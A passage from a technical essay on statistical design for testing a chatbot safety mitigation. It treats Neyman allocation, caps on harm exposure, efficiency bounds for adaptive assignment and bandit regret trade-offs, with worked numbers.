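The variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), is largest when the harm rate p is one half. The more harmful arm therefore has the higher variance whenever the two arms' harm rates add up to less than 100%, as they do when both are below one half. The most precise split then sends more traffic to the more harmful arm. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2020) describes the same conflict for patients and calls it "clearly an ethical problem". In simulations, *A computational method for type I error rate control* (2025) found that patients did worse under Neyman allocation than under equal allocation whenever the worse treatment's success rate was closer to 50% than the better treatment's.

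When harm is very common, the conflict disappears because the split that is best for precision also protects more people. Suppose the company tests the mitigation on adversarial traffic, where attackers succeed in 95% of control conversations and 40% of mitigated ones. Outcomes in the control arm are nearly all the same, so their standard deviation is 0.22, compared with 0.49 in the mitigated arm. The most precise split sends only 31% of traffic to the control arm and reduces V from 0.575 with an equal split to 0.501.

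*Is 1:1 Always Most Powerful?* (Pin, Baas and colleagues, 2025) argues that trials should use unequal splits more often, partly because patients benefit. Its simulated cancer trial compares a 5% response rate on placebo with 30% on the new drug, so the better arm is the noisier one. With a safety mitigation on ordinary traffic, the better arm is the less noisy one. Moving from an even split to the most precise one seems a poor trade in the chatbot example, because the company could run a 10% smaller test but about 20% more conversations would go without the mitigation.

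Wrongly guessing which arm has more variable outcomes can also make an effect much harder to detect. In a second simulation by Pin and colleagues, the standard deviation of outcomes was four times as large in the treatment arm as in the control arm. The chance of detecting the effect was 89.0% with equal arms and 96.4% with the ideal split, which gave the treatment arm four patients for every one in the control arm. It fell to 76.2% when the control arm got twice as many patients as the treatment arm.

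### Capping the share without the mitigation

Suppose the company decides that at most a share c of traffic may go without the mitigation. It then minimises V subject to E[1 − e(X)] ≤ c. The standard method adds the constraint to the objective with a multiplier λ:

V(e) + λ·(E[1 − e(X)] − c)

Setting the derivative with respect to e(x) to zero gives

σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x))² − σ₁²(x)/e(x)² = λ

The left side is the rate at which V falls as the company moves a little of this traffic to the control arm. Without a cap, that rate is zero at the best split. Under a binding cap, it is positive and must be the same for all kinds of traffic, since otherwise the company could lower V by swapping one kind for another in the control arm. The multiplier λ also measures the precision gained by relaxing the cap, since a slight increase in c lowers V by λ times that increase. Armstrong gives a general version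 that allows several caps, each on any weighted combination of the arms' shares.

For the chatbot without covariates, a 10% cap gives

V = 0.0025/0.9 + 0.0099/0.1 ≈ 0.102

This is about four times the value at an even split, so the standard error doubles. Nearly all of V comes from the control arm. The multiplier λ is about 0.99. Raising the cap by one percentage point lowers V by 0.0090, less than 0.01λ = 0.0099, because λ shrinks as the cap rises.

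| Cap on the control arm's share | V | Multiplier λ | Conversations needed for a standard error of 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.201 | 3.96 | 800,000 |
| 10% | 0.102 | 0.99 | 410,000 |
| 20% | 0.053 | 0.24 | 210,000 |
| 50% | 0.025 | 0.03 | 99,000 |
| 67% or more | 0.022 | 0 | 89,000 |

Raising the cap on control traffic by one percentage point improves precision about 33 times as much at a 10% cap as at a 50% cap. A cautious company therefore loses little precision by ruling out control shares above 50%, but loses a lot by lowering the cap from 10% to 5%.

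### Capping expected harm instead

Capping the control arm's share of traffic can lead to more harm when the company also uses a risk flag to split traffic. Sending a flat 10% of all traffic to the control arm gives V ≈ 0.072. The split that minimises V under the same cap sends 57% of flagged conversations there and 9% of the rest, which roughly halves V to 0.037. But the mitigation matters most in flagged conversations, and this split withholds it from most of them. It therefore causes nearly five times as much excess harm as the flat split, meaning harm that occurs because some conversations did not get the safer arm.

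Capping the excess harm itself avoids this. The constraint becomes

E[(1 − e(X))·(μ₀(X) − μ₁(X))] ≤ h

and the condition for the best split becomes

σ₀²(x)/(1 − e(x))² − σ₁²(x)/e(x)² = λ·(μ₀(x) − μ₁(x))

Control traffic now counts against the limit in proportion to the harm that the mitigation would have prevented. If h equals the excess harm of the flat 10% split, the best design sends 9.5% of flagged conversations and 12.2% of the rest to the control arm. Its V is 0.071, barely below the flat split's 0.072. When harm is rare and the mitigation prevents the same proportion of it everywhere, the variance and the preventable harm both rise in proportion to the harm rate. Each excess harm then adds about the same precision no matter which user suffers it, so the company gains almost nothing by targeting risky users.

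A harm cap depends on the effect the test is supposed to measure, so the company would have to start from a cautious guess. A share cap needs no such guess, and combining it with a flat split prevents the concentration on risky users.

Statisticians who design clinical trials also consider the reverse problem, in which they fix the precision and minimise the expected number of bad outcomes in the trial. *Response-adaptive randomization* (2014) calls the solution for yes-or-no outcomes the RSIHR allocation, after its inventors' initials. Each arm's share is proportional to the square root of its success rate. The better arm always gets the larger share, but when harm is rare both success rates are close to one, so the split is nearly equal. For the chatbot, the mitigated arm would get 50.1% of traffic.

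Review capacity can be another limit, for example if human reviewers can grade only 10% of conversations for harm. In Armstrong's framework, the chance of putting a conversation in an arm and grading it should then be proportional to the standard deviation for that arm and kind of traffic, as long as the chances do not add up to more than one. The best plan for the chatbot grades 97% of flagged conversations and 8% of the rest, which gives V ≈ 0.068, compared with 0.183 for grading a random 10% under an even split. Choosing which conversations to grade exposes nobody to extra risk, and here it improves precision far more than fine-tuning the split between arms.

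### Several mitigations at once

A company often has several candidate mitigations and one control arm, which barely changes the algebra. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows, for a general problem of this kind, that when the nⱼ have a fixed total, the sum of the terms aⱼ/nⱼ is smallest when each nⱼ is proportional to √aⱼ. The remaining step is to work out each arm's aⱼ.

Li and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Semiparametric Efficiency in Sequential Experiments*, do this for almost any set of targets. They minimise the total squared error over all the effects that the company wants to estimate. In their generalised Neyman rule, an arm's share at covariates x is proportional to √tr(Mₐ(x)), where tr(Mₐ(x)) adds up the variance that the arm contributes to each estimate, before dividing by its share of traffic. With K mitigations compared against one control, each mitigated arm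 enters one comparison and the control arm enters K. The shares are therefore proportional to

√K·σ₀(x) for the control arm, and σₐ(x) for mitigation a

Suppose three mitigations reduce the chatbot's 1% harm rate to 0.5%, 0.25% and 0.1%. The split that minimizes total squared error gives 53% of traffic to the control arm and 22%, 15% and 10% to the three mitigations. Four equal arms would need 45% more traffic to achieve the same error, a larger increase than in the two-arm test.

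The company might still refuse to leave more than 10% of traffic without any mitigation. Li and Simchi-Levi handle such limits by minimising the same sum over only the splits the company allows. In this example, the cap roughly triples the total squared error.

### Why no split suits every question

With three mitigations, the rule above is for comparing each of them with the control arm. If the company only wanted to know which of the two strongest mitigations was better, it should give the control arm no traffic. Hahn and colleagues found that the best split also depended on the comparison for another charity, which was testing a fundraising insert about research. For large past donors, the best share for the research insert was 63% when it was compared with no insert, but 46% when it was compared with an insert telling a story, because donations varied even more after the story insert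 than after the research insert.

The best split also depends on whether the company wants to estimate the absolute or the percentage reduction in harm. The chatbot's mitigation prevents 0.75 harms per hundred conversations, or 75% of all harm, and a company might want either number. For the percentage, the best shares are proportional to each arm's standard deviation divided by its harm rate. This puts 67% of traffic in the mitigated arm, the reverse of the best split for the absolute difference. A company that used the best split for the difference would need 50% more traffic than necessary to estimate the percentage. An even split needs 11% more traffic than the best split for either estimate.

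The choice of estimator can also change the best split. *Efficient Adaptive Experimental Design for Average Treatment Effect Estimation* (Kato, Ishihara and colleagues, 2021) derives the best split for plain inverse weighting with the true assignment probabilities. The shares then depend on the average of the squared outcome instead of its variance. On the adversarial traffic, this puts 61% in the control arm, compared with 31% under the best split for AIPW. The company should change the estimator before it changes the split, because even at its own best split, plain inverse weighting has more than four times the variance of AIPW.

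If the goal is instead to test whether the arms differ at all, a common choice is the score test, which computes its standard error from the pooled harm rate of both arms. *Revisiting Optimal Allocations for Binary Responses* (2025) found that the split minimising this standard error reverses Neyman's, so the chatbot's safer arm would get 67% of traffic. *Are adaptive allocation designs beneficial for improving power in binary response trials?* (2011) disputes the common claim that Neyman allocation maximises the chance of detecting a difference.

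Safety tests usually have more than one outcome. Suppose the mitigation also raises the rate of needless refusals from 2% to 6%. Refusals vary more in the mitigated arm, so the best split for measuring them gives the control arm 37% of traffic, while the best split for measuring harm gives it 67%. Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none, and advised sampling in proportion to stratum size when a survey covers many unrelated characteristics. In a two-arm test, the equivalent is an even split. Armstrong gives similar advice for tests where the company expects a small effect, since the two variances will then be nearly equal. For a new mitigation with an unknown effect and several outcomes to track, an even split is a sensible default, provided the company is willing to leave half its traffic without the mitigation.

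## Whether adaptive assignment can beat the bound

The Neyman allocation depends on variances that a company can only guess before a test starts. Hahn, Hirano and Karlan propose estimating them from a first wave and then adjusting the split. But Hahn's proof does not cover such adaptive tests, because it assumes that the record of each conversation, including its arm, is an independent draw.

Dependence between assignments can make an average more precise, because errors that tend to have opposite signs partly cancel. In the chatbot example, pairing conversations that have the same risk flag lowers V for the raw difference in harm rates from about 0.0247 to 0.0198, which is Hahn's bound for an even split. Without the proof, we could not rule out that some other kind of dependence would lower V below the bound.

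### Designs that balance covariates

Adaptive assignment cannot beat the bound if it reacts only to covariates. Rafi studied stratified experiments, in which the experimenter sorts units into groups and sets a target share of each group to treat. The experimenter can meet these targets in several ways, from independent coin flips to shuffled blocks with exact counts. The choice can change the variance of a simple estimator, but Rafi proved that it does not change the bound, which is Hahn's formula with the target shares as assignment probabilities.

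*On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* extends this to matched pairs and to re-randomisation, where the experimenter redraws the whole assignment until the arms look balanced. In large samples, the error of any regular estimator is approximately the sum of a normal variable with variance V/n and independent noise, so its variance can't be below V/n.

Pairing helps the raw difference because it removes chance imbalance between the arms. If η is the mitigated arm's share and g(x) measures how strongly covariates x predict harm, the imbalance is

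(1/√n) · Σ (Aᵢ − η)·g(Xᵢ)

With coin flips, this sum stays random however large the test is, but with good pairing it shrinks to zero. The paper proves that the simple estimator reaches the bound only if the sum shrinks to zero. The only variation left is then the variation in harm that the covariates do not predict, which an assignment rule based only on covariates cannot balance.

A rule that also sees past outcomes has more to work with, and neither paper covers such rules.

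### What an adaptive rule may know

Armstrong first posted an answer for these rules in 2022 and revised it in May 2026. The result rests on assumptions that favor the experimenter. Each unit's covariates and potential outcomes are an independent draw from one large population. The experimenter sees the covariates of all n units before assigning any of them, which is impossible in a live test. The experimenter then assigns units one at a time, and each assignment may depend in any way on all the covariates, every outcome so far and a source of random numbers.

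This description covers matched pairs, pilot studies, weekly rollouts and rules that send more traffic to the arm that looks safer. It also covers rules that use less information, for instance because human graders take a week to label each conversation, and rules that involve no randomization. If units are independent draws, assigning the first half to control and the second half to the mitigated arm is as good as assigning them at random, because the order in which units arrive is unrelated to their characteristics.

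Armstrong fixes the number of units in advance, so the theorem does not cover rules that decide when to stop a test, for example to protect its participants. The theorem also assumes independent draws, which is a strong assumption for live traffic because it changes from week to week. But this assumption is about the traffic, not the assignment rule, so it does not resolve the original puzzle.

### Why every rule faces the same limit

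Write f for the density of the covariates, and p₁ and p₀ for the distributions of the outcome in each arm given the covariates. The likelihood of everything the company observes is, apart from the random numbers,

Π f(xᵢ)·p_{aᵢ}(yᵢ | xᵢ)

The likelihood has one factor for each unit's covariates and one for its outcome in the arm it was assigned to. The assignment rule adds no factor that depends on the unknown distributions, because the company wrote the rule.

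Now take a path through the true distribution, as in the derivation of Hahn's bound, and compare the truth with a point a distance h/√n along it. Armstrong shows that the logarithm of the ratio of the two likelihoods is approximately

h·S − ½·h²·I

Here S is the sum of the units' scores divided by √n, and I is the average information per unit. Lucien Le Cam's version of this expansion, a standard tool of large-sample theory, applies to independent data. Armstrong shows that the expansion also holds under adaptive assignment.

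The bound still holds under adaptive assignment because the scores remain uncorrelated. The rule can use past outcomes to choose the arm for the next conversation, but the outcome in that arm is a new draw, and its score averages zero given everything that came before. Later scores therefore can't systematically cancel earlier ones, and the variance of their sum is still the sum of their variances.

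That leaves one way for a clever rule to gain, which is to send units where they carry more information. The least favourable path for the Neyman allocation closes it off. Along this path, one unit with covariates x carries information

σ₁²(x)/e*(x)² in the mitigated arm and σ₀²(x)/(1 − e*(x))² in the control arm

By definition, the Neyman allocation makes these two quantities equal, and both are (σ₁(x) + σ₀(x))². The average information is therefore the same under every rule and equals V*, the smallest value of Hahn's bound over all splits.

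The chatbot without covariates shows the mechanism in numbers. Its outcome variance is 0.0099 in the control arm and 0.0025 in the mitigated arm. Suppose the alternative to the truth is a control rate higher by 2δ and a mitigated rate lower by δ. The shift in the control arm is twice as large, but the noise there has twice the standard deviation, so a single conversation is equally useful in either arm:

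(2δ)²/0.0099 ≈ 404δ² in control and δ²/0.0025 ≈ 401δ² in the mitigated arm

The effect differs by 3δ between the two cases, so the Cramér–Rao bound is about (3δ)²/(n·402δ²) ≈ 0.022/n, which is V*/n. This holds whichever arm each conversation is assigned to.

For any sequence of assignment rules and estimators, the worst mean squared error near the true distribution is at least V*/n in large tests. Adaptive assignment therefore gains nothing over the best fixed split.

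### A game against nature

Armstrong explains the theorem as a game in which the researcher picks an assignment rule and an estimator, and an opponent called nature picks the path. Nature's best choice makes the researcher indifferent between all assignments, much as a good mixed strategy in poker leaves the other player with no better reply.

On the least favourable path, a test that sends every conversation to the mitigated arm is as informative as any other. Someone who knew the path could work out the control rate from the mitigated rate, because the two move together. No company knows the path, so in practice such a test provides no information about the control arm. The theorem therefore gives a lower bound that applies to all assignment rules, but many rules do much worse.

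Armstrong also proves a version with limits on exposure. Suppose at most 10% of the chatbot's traffic may go without the mitigation. The floor is then the V of the best fixed split under that cap, about 0.102. Information is no longer equal across arms. On the new least favourable path, a control conversation carries about 0.99 units of information and a mitigated one about 0.003. The difference is the multiplier λ from the capped problem. A rule could gain only by sending more traffic to control, and the cap forbids it. (A rule that uses less than its allowance collects less information. Armstrong handles this case by adding imaginary data to make up the shortfall, which can only help the estimator, so the floor still holds.)

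The cap only has to hold on average over the conversations in the test, apart from an error that vanishes as the test grows, so the control share can vary during the test. The company could split the first fifth of the traffic evenly and then drop the control arm, or save all its control traffic for the end. Under Armstrong's premises, neither schedule beats a steady 10% control share.

### A bound for the design actually used

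Armstrong's theorem compares every design with the best one, so it is weak for a design far from the best. If the chatbot test ends with 5% of traffic in the control arm, Hahn's formula gives a V of 0.201, nine times V*. Rafi and *On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* both point out this gap. Their bounds use the design's actual split but don't cover assignment rules that react to outcomes.

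Li and Simchi-Levi supplied a bound of this kind for adaptive designs in June 2026. They consider any non-anticipating design, meaning one whose assignments may use whatever the company already knows but not outcomes that are still to come. Let e_t(x) be the probability that unit t would go to the mitigated arm if its covariates were x. In an adaptive test this probability depends on the history, so it would differ if the company could run the test again. The average assignment probability averages it over all units and over all possible histories:

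ē(x) = (1/n) · Σ E[e_t(x)]

Their theorem is that

variance of the estimate ≥ V(ē)/n

where V is Hahn's formula. A design can be as intricate as the company likes, and for this bound only its average matters. A rollout that gives the mitigated arm 10% of traffic in the first week and 90% in an equally busy second week has the same bound as a steady even split. The theorem also holds at every sample size, while Armstrong's describes large tests only.

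In return, it requires the estimator to be locally unbiased. The estimate's mean must equal τ at the true distribution, and must change at the same rate as τ if the distribution moves slightly along the least favourable path. This rules out an estimator that always reports zero. AIPW is exactly locally unbiased if the company weights by the probabilities it actually used and predicts each outcome from earlier data only. A plain difference in harm rates can fail the condition, because adaptive assignment can bias an arm's average. In large tests, it is enough for the local bias to shrink faster than 1/√n.

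To prove the bound, let φ be the efficient influence function at the average split ē, and let Z be the sum of φ/V(ē) over all units. Z is the score of the whole test along the least favourable path. Its terms are uncorrelated, for the reason already given, so its variance is the sum of their variances. On average, a share ē of units is in the mitigated arm, so this sum is n/V(ē), as in the derivation of Hahn's formula. Local unbiasedness makes the covariance between the estimate and Z equal to one. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the variance of the estimate is therefore at least 1/Var(Z) = V(ē)/n.

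Li and Simchi-Levi also assume positivity, meaning that every arm has at least some fixed positive probability at every step. Their proof doesn't require a condition this strong. Matched pairs, one of their own examples, violate it because the first unit's coin flip determines the second unit's arm, so the second unit's probability of getting each arm is 0 or 1. The proof still holds for matched pairs because it divides only by the average probability, which is one half.

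| | Armstrong | Li and Simchi-Levi |
|---|---|---|
| Split used in Hahn's formula | The best one | The design's own average |
| Condition on the estimator | None, but the bound is on the worst case near the truth | Local unbiasedness |
| Sample size | Large | Any |
| Floor on V for a steady 5% control share in the chatbot test | 0.022 | 0.201 |

### Choosing who enters the test

Some experiments choose participants from an eligible pool before assigning them to arms. Cytrynbaum (2021), in *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments*, studied designs that use matched groups at both stages. One example is a trial of unconditional cash payments in the United States, which had 14,573 eligible people and a budget for 3,000. The researchers drew a stratified sample, matched the participants into groups of three and gave one person in each group $1,000 a month.

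According to Li and Simchi-Levi, Cytrynbaum conjectured that the limit for such designs is again that of an independent experiment with the same average probabilities. They proved it. If π₁(x) and π₀(x) are the average chances that an eligible unit both enters the test and goes to the given arm, the bound is

Var(τ(X)) + E[σ₁²(X)/π₁(X)] + E[σ₀²(X)/π₀(X)]

A version of the bound also holds when the experimenter learns some covariates only after choosing the participants. It has extra terms for the information the experimenter lacked at each stage, but this closed form requires that the average chances factor into a sampling probability and an assignment probability.

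Suppose the company enters a random 10% of the chatbot's conversations into an evenly split test. If it has run the flag classifier on all traffic, V is about 0.183 per eligible conversation. If it runs the classifier only on the conversations in the test, V rises to 0.198, because the company then knows less about how common flagged requests are. *Longitudinal Adaptive Experimental Design for Learning Multiple Target Estimands* (Zhang and van der Laan, 2026) applies the same efficiency criterion to experiments that choose a treatment several times for each participant.

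### When the average hides an unstable rule

Averaging over possible histories can make a poor design look good. Suppose a company tests two equally safe arms, with no covariates and an outcome variance of 1 in each arm. After a tiny pilot, it sends 90% of traffic to whichever arm looks safer. Because the arms are equally safe, each is equally likely to be chosen, so half of all possible runs end at about 90/10 and half at about 10/90.

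The average assignment probability is one half, so Li and Simchi-Levi's bound is 1/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 4, divided by n. Armstrong's is also 4, since an even split is the best one here. But no run has an even split. Once the pilot is over, the test is an ordinary experiment with a fixed 90/10 split, and Hahn's formula gives

V = 1/0.9 + 1/0.1 ≈ 11.1

Both theorems are correct, and both understate the variance by a factor of about 2.8.

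Li and Simchi-Levi's condition permits this because it requires the estimate to be unbiased across runs, but not within each run. A statistic with variance 4/n exists on paper. It is the true effect plus the sample average of φ, computed with ē = ½ and the true means. If the mitigated arm's mean then rises by δ, this statistic rises by 1.8δ in the runs that gave that arm 90% of traffic, and by 0.2δ in the others. The average rise is δ, as the condition requires, but the statistic rises by the wrong amount in every run. It also can't be used in practice, because computing it requires knowing the true effect.

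The size of the gap follows from the shape of V, which is convex, meaning that it curves upward. For a convex function, the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality), so

average of V over runs ≥ V at the average split

Small wobbles between runs cost almost nothing, and large ones are ruinous.

| Splits in which runs end, with equal chance | V in each run | Traffic needed, relative to a steady even split |
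|---|---|---|
| 55/45 or 45/55 | 4.04 | 1.01 times |
| 70/30 or 30/70 | 4.76 | 1.19 times |
| 90/10 or 10/90 | 11.1 | 2.8 times |
| 99/1 or 1/99 | 101 | 25 times |

Changing the traffic split within a run need not reduce precision. If every run gives an arm 90% of traffic in the first half and 10% in the second, the arms receive equal traffic over each run. As long as harm rates do not drift, the company can pool the halves and reach a V of 4. It loses precision only when the overall split differs from one run to the next.

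*On the Efficiency of Highly Stratified Experiments* avoids the problem because its theorem assumes that the mitigated arm's share settles at one fixed value for every kind of traffic as the test grows. A design that flips one coin to choose between a 90/10 and a 10/90 split for the whole test violates this assumption, even though each conversation is equally likely to be assigned to either arm.

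The average split can mislead even when the arms really differ. Suppose the chatbot company splits its first 1,000 conversations evenly, then sends 90% of a much larger test to the arm with fewer harms, with ties going to the mitigated arm. It expects five harms in the control arm and 1.25 in the mitigated arm. In about 3.5% of runs, the control arm has fewer harms by chance, so 90% of the later traffic goes without the mitigation. These runs raise the average control share from 10% to 12.8%, where V is 0.080. In the other 96.5% of runs, V is 0.102, so the company needs 27% more traffic than the bound at the average split suggests. A company should therefore calculate its expected precision from the range of possible final splits.

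### What a rule can learn

Adaptive assignment can still help a company find a good split that it could not have chosen in advance. Armstrong explains that the two-wave design reaches V* in large samples if the first wave, or pilot, grows without limit as the test grows but becomes a vanishing share of it. The variance estimates become accurate as the pilot grows. Different runs then end near the same split, and the gap between the average and the actual run shrinks toward zero.

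Adaptive assignment can only modestly reduce the size of a two-arm test. An evenly split test needs to be at most twice as large as one with the best split, so an adaptive rule can at most halve its size. In the chatbot example, the reduction is at most 10%.

An evenly split pilot of 20,000 conversations would be enough to achieve nearly all of that gain. With about 100 harms in the control arm and 25 in the mitigated arm, the estimated best share for control would typically be within three percentage points of the true 67%, an error that reduces precision by less than 1%. The company could make up for the pilot's even split afterward, because only the overall share matters. In a test of 100,000 conversations, it could send about 71% of the remaining 80,000 to control and finish at the best split.

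A pilot of 1,000 would be risky because there is a 29% chance that its mitigated arm would contain no harm. The estimated variance there would then be zero, and the formula would send all later traffic to control. The test would end with 500 mitigated conversations out of 100,000 and a V of about 0.51, twenty times that of an even split. Armstrong therefore advises relying on prior beliefs about the variances if a small part of the sample cannot give a reliable estimate. Setting a minimum share for each arm also limits the loss of precision. If the company kept the mitigated arm at 20% of traffic or more, then after the same pilot result it would need only about 11% more conversations than with the best split to reach the same precision.

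## What moving traffic to the safer arm costs

If the chatbot company cared only about precision, it would send two thirds of its traffic to the control arm, where harm varies more. In practice, it will probably want to move traffic to the mitigated arm as soon as that arm looks safer. The effect on precision depends on what the company holds constant. In a test of fixed size, the estimate becomes much less precise. If the company extends the test until it reaches the same precision, somewhat fewer people come to harm, but the test needs far more traffic. If it keeps the control arm the same size and adds traffic only to the mitigated arm, the estimate can only become more precise.

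### Fixed traffic, fixed precision and fixed exposure

Every thousand conversations in the control arm lead to 7.5 excess harms. In a test of 100,000 conversations, an even split therefore leads to 375 excess harms and gives a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Reducing the control arm to 10% of traffic lowers the excess harms to 75 but raises the standard error to 0.10 points, and reducing it to 1% lowers them to about 8 but raises the standard error to 0.32 points. With a 1% control share, the true effect of 0.75 points is 2.4 standard errors, and a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 1.37 points. The company would know that the mitigation probably helps, but not whether it prevents a little of the harm or nearly all of it.

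The picture changes if the company insists on a standard error of 0.05 points and lets the test grow.

| Control arm's share | Total conversations | Control conversations | Excess harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% | 89,000 | 59,500 | 446 |
| 50% | 99,000 | 49,600 | 372 |
| 20% | 210,000 | 42,100 | 316 |
| 10% | 407,000 | 40,700 | 305 |
| 1% | 3,970,000 | 39,700 | 298 |

Cutting the control share from 50% to 10% quadruples the traffic the test needs and prevents 67 harms. Cutting it further to 1% takes almost ten times as much traffic as a 10% share would and prevents about seven more harms.

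The same arithmetic applies to an adaptive test. Suppose the company splits its first 20,000 conversations evenly and then sends 80% of traffic to the mitigated arm. If it stops at 100,000 conversations, it causes 195 excess harms and its estimate has a standard error of 0.064 points. To reduce the standard error to 0.05 points, it must continue to about 183,000 conversations, which raises the total to 320 excess harms.

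With the control arm fixed at 40,000 conversations, a mitigated arm of the same size gives a standard error of 0.056 points. Increasing the mitigated arm to 360,000 lowers the error to 0.050, and an unlimited arm would lower it only slightly further. As long as harm rates don't drift, extra traffic in the safer arm never reduces precision. The fixed-size test loses precision only because it takes conversations out of the control arm. A company with more traffic than it needs can therefore choose the size of its control arm first and give the mitigation to everyone else.

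### The floor on control exposure

Without covariates, a test with n₀ control and n₁ mitigated conversations has

variance = σ₀²/n₀ + σ₁²/n₁ ≥ σ₀²/n₀

The excess harm is n₀·|τ|, the number of control conversations times the harm that the mitigation would have prevented in each. Multiplying the two gives

variance × excess harm ≥ σ₀²·|τ|

For a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, the company needs at least 0.0099/0.0005² = 39,600 control conversations, which lead to 297 excess harms. This minimum is the same however large the mitigated arm grows.

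The same floor applies to expected excess harm under adaptive assignment, provided the estimator is locally unbiased and the assignment rule does not use future outcomes. Under Li and Simchi-Levi's bound for adaptive designs, the estimator's variance is at least V(ē)/n, where ē is the average assignment probability. Since V(ē) is at least σ₀²/(1 − ē), the variance is at least σ₀² divided by n(1 − ē), the expected number of control conversations.

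An even split causes 372 excess harms, and a mitigated arm of unlimited size could prevent only a fifth of them. When harm is rare and the mitigation prevents a proportion r of it, the largest possible reduction in excess harms at fixed precision is about (1 − r)/(2 − r). That is a third for a mitigation that halves harm and 9% for one that prevents 90% of it. The reduction is smaller for better mitigations because the safer arm already contributes little of the variance under an even split.

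The floor also implies a minimum number of excess harms for a given result. If the company wants the effect to be k times its standard error, the excess harm must be at least k²·σ₀²/|τ|, which is about k²/r for rare harms. The base rate cancels out, so showing a 75% reduction at three standard errors requires at least 12 excess harms, whether harm occurs in one conversation in a hundred or one in a million. The rarer harm takes more traffic to measure, but the minimum is the same. Showing a 10% reduction, also at three standard errors, requires at least 90 excess harms.

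Covariates lower the floor. If the mitigation does not increase harm for any kind of traffic, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

variance × excess harm ≥ (E[σ₀(X)·√|τ(X)|])²

The classifier that flags 2% of opening requests lowers the minimum number of excess harms needed for a standard error of 0.05 points from 295 to 200. With an even split, using the flag in the analysis lowers excess harms from about 370 to 296. That is about the same as the minimum without the flag, which would require an unlimited mitigated arm, and it shortens the test instead of lengthening it.

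The floor exists because mitigated conversations carry no information about the control arm's harm rate. *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization* (Zuo and Qin, 2025) studies a retail version of the problem, in which a shop wants to compare the revenue from different sets of products while losing as little revenue as possible. There, the most profitable displays can carry information about the others. If they provide all the information the comparison needs, the comparison costs nothing. Otherwise, the variance is inversely proportional to the revenue the shop is willing to lose, and the paper derives the exact constant. In the chatbot test, the corresponding constant is σ₀²·|τ|.

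Zuo and Qin's shop can sometimes get the missing information with little loss by displaying a set of products outside the comparison, because customers' preferences for a product carry over from one display to another. A company that tests two unrelated versions of a model cannot use what it learns about one version's harm rate to estimate the other's unless it adds an assumption that connects the two.

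### Why a bandit algorithm measures the weaker arm badly

A bandit algorithm assigns units one at a time so as to lose as little as possible along the way. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, and the loss, which the literature calls regret, is here the excess harm. Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, asked how accurately such an experiment can also estimate the difference between two arms. They proved that for every assignment rule and every estimator, the worst case of

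estimation error × √regret

stays above a positive constant as the test grows. Halving the worst-case error therefore takes about four times the regret. This is the floor again with a square root taken.

The proof compares two cases that differ only in the harm rate of the weaker arm, which here is the control. Suppose harm occurs in 0.25% of mitigated conversations in both cases, but in 1% of control conversations in one case and 1.2% in the other. The mitigation then reduces harm by 0.75 percentage points in the first case and 0.95 in the second. An estimate closer to one of these values is at least 0.1 points away from the other. Only control conversations provide evidence about which case holds, so even a million more mitigated conversations would not help. With 1,000 control conversations, the company expects 10 harms in one case and 12 in the other, and even the best possible guess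 is wrong about 38% of the time.

Simchi-Levi and Wang generalize this in the paper's online appendix. They consider two possible effects, ξ and ξ + 2φ, and use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the resulting records would differ. Each unit in the weaker arm adds an amount roughly proportional to φ², and the expected number of such units is the regret R divided by ξ. The total divergence is therefore at most 16φ²R/(3ξ). If φ = √(3ξ/(32R)), the records are too similar to separate reliably, and for at least one of the two effects the estimate misses by φ or more with probability at least one quarter. The error therefore shrinks no faster than 1/√R.

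The theorem has to refer to the worst case because an estimator that always returned 0.75 points would have no error if the true effect were 0.75 points. The floor instead excludes such estimators by applying only to locally unbiased ones.

With good bandit algorithms, regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of units. In 1985, Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins found the slowest growth that a generally reliable rule can achieve. For the chatbot, that minimum is about ln(n)/0.0064 control conversations in a test of n conversations, where 0.0064 measures how strongly one control conversation distinguishes the control rate from the mitigated rate. A test of 100,000 conversations would include about 1,800 control conversations, and a test of 100 million would include about 2,900. This thousandfold increase in test size would reduce the standard error only from about 0.23 to 0.19 points,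 whereas a fixed split would reduce it by a factor of 32. Qin and Russo (2024) point out in *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* that algorithms that minimise regret are slow to gather the evidence for a decision to deploy.

Simchi-Levi and Wang's design lets the experimenter choose a point between these extremes. The experimenter tries both arms until one is clearly worse, then gives unit t the worse arm with a probability proportional to 1/t^α, where α is set between 0 and 1. At α = 0, the worse arm keeps a constant share of traffic, so regret grows in proportion to n and the error shrinks like 1/√n. At α = 1, regret grows only logarithmically, but the guarantee on the error stops improving. For values in between, regret grows like n^(1−α) and the error shrinks like 1/√(n^(1−α)), apart from logarithmic factors. At α = ½, a hundred times more traffic causes about ten times the excess harm and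 reduces the error to about a third.

Simchi-Levi and Wang simulated the design 1,000 times on two arms, one with rewards from 0.6 to 1 and the other with rewards from −1 to −0.6. A standard bandit algorithm had the least regret, and an evenly randomised trial gave the most stable estimates. Raising α lowered regret but made the estimates more variable, with more outliers. These two arms are unusually easy to tell apart because their rewards never overlap. The arms of a safety test would be harder to tell apart because nearly every conversation in either arm ends without harm.

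The 2025 journal version, also called *Multi-armed Bandit Experimental Design*, adds a design for tests that can update their split only a few times, such as when human graders return their labels in batches. *Online Experimental Design With Estimation-Regret Trade-off Under Network Interference* (2024) covers the same trade-off when units influence one another. *Adaptive Combinatorial Experimental Design* (Xie, Cao and Xu, 2026) covers it when each unit gets a combination of interventions, and shows that seeing a separate outcome for each intervention improves the estimates without changing the order of the regret. A company that tests several filters together could therefore improve its estimates by logging what each one blocks.

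### When another design is better on both counts

One design dominates another if it causes no more harm and has no more error, and is clearly better on at least one of them. With fixed traffic and no covariates, a control share above the Neyman allocation is dominated, because lowering it to that allocation improves both safety and precision. An even split is therefore dominated on the chatbot's adversarial traffic, where the Neyman share for control is 31%, but not on its ordinary traffic, where that share is 67%. On the adversarial traffic, cutting control's share from 50% to 31% improves precision and lowers excess harm from 275 to 169 per thousand conversations.

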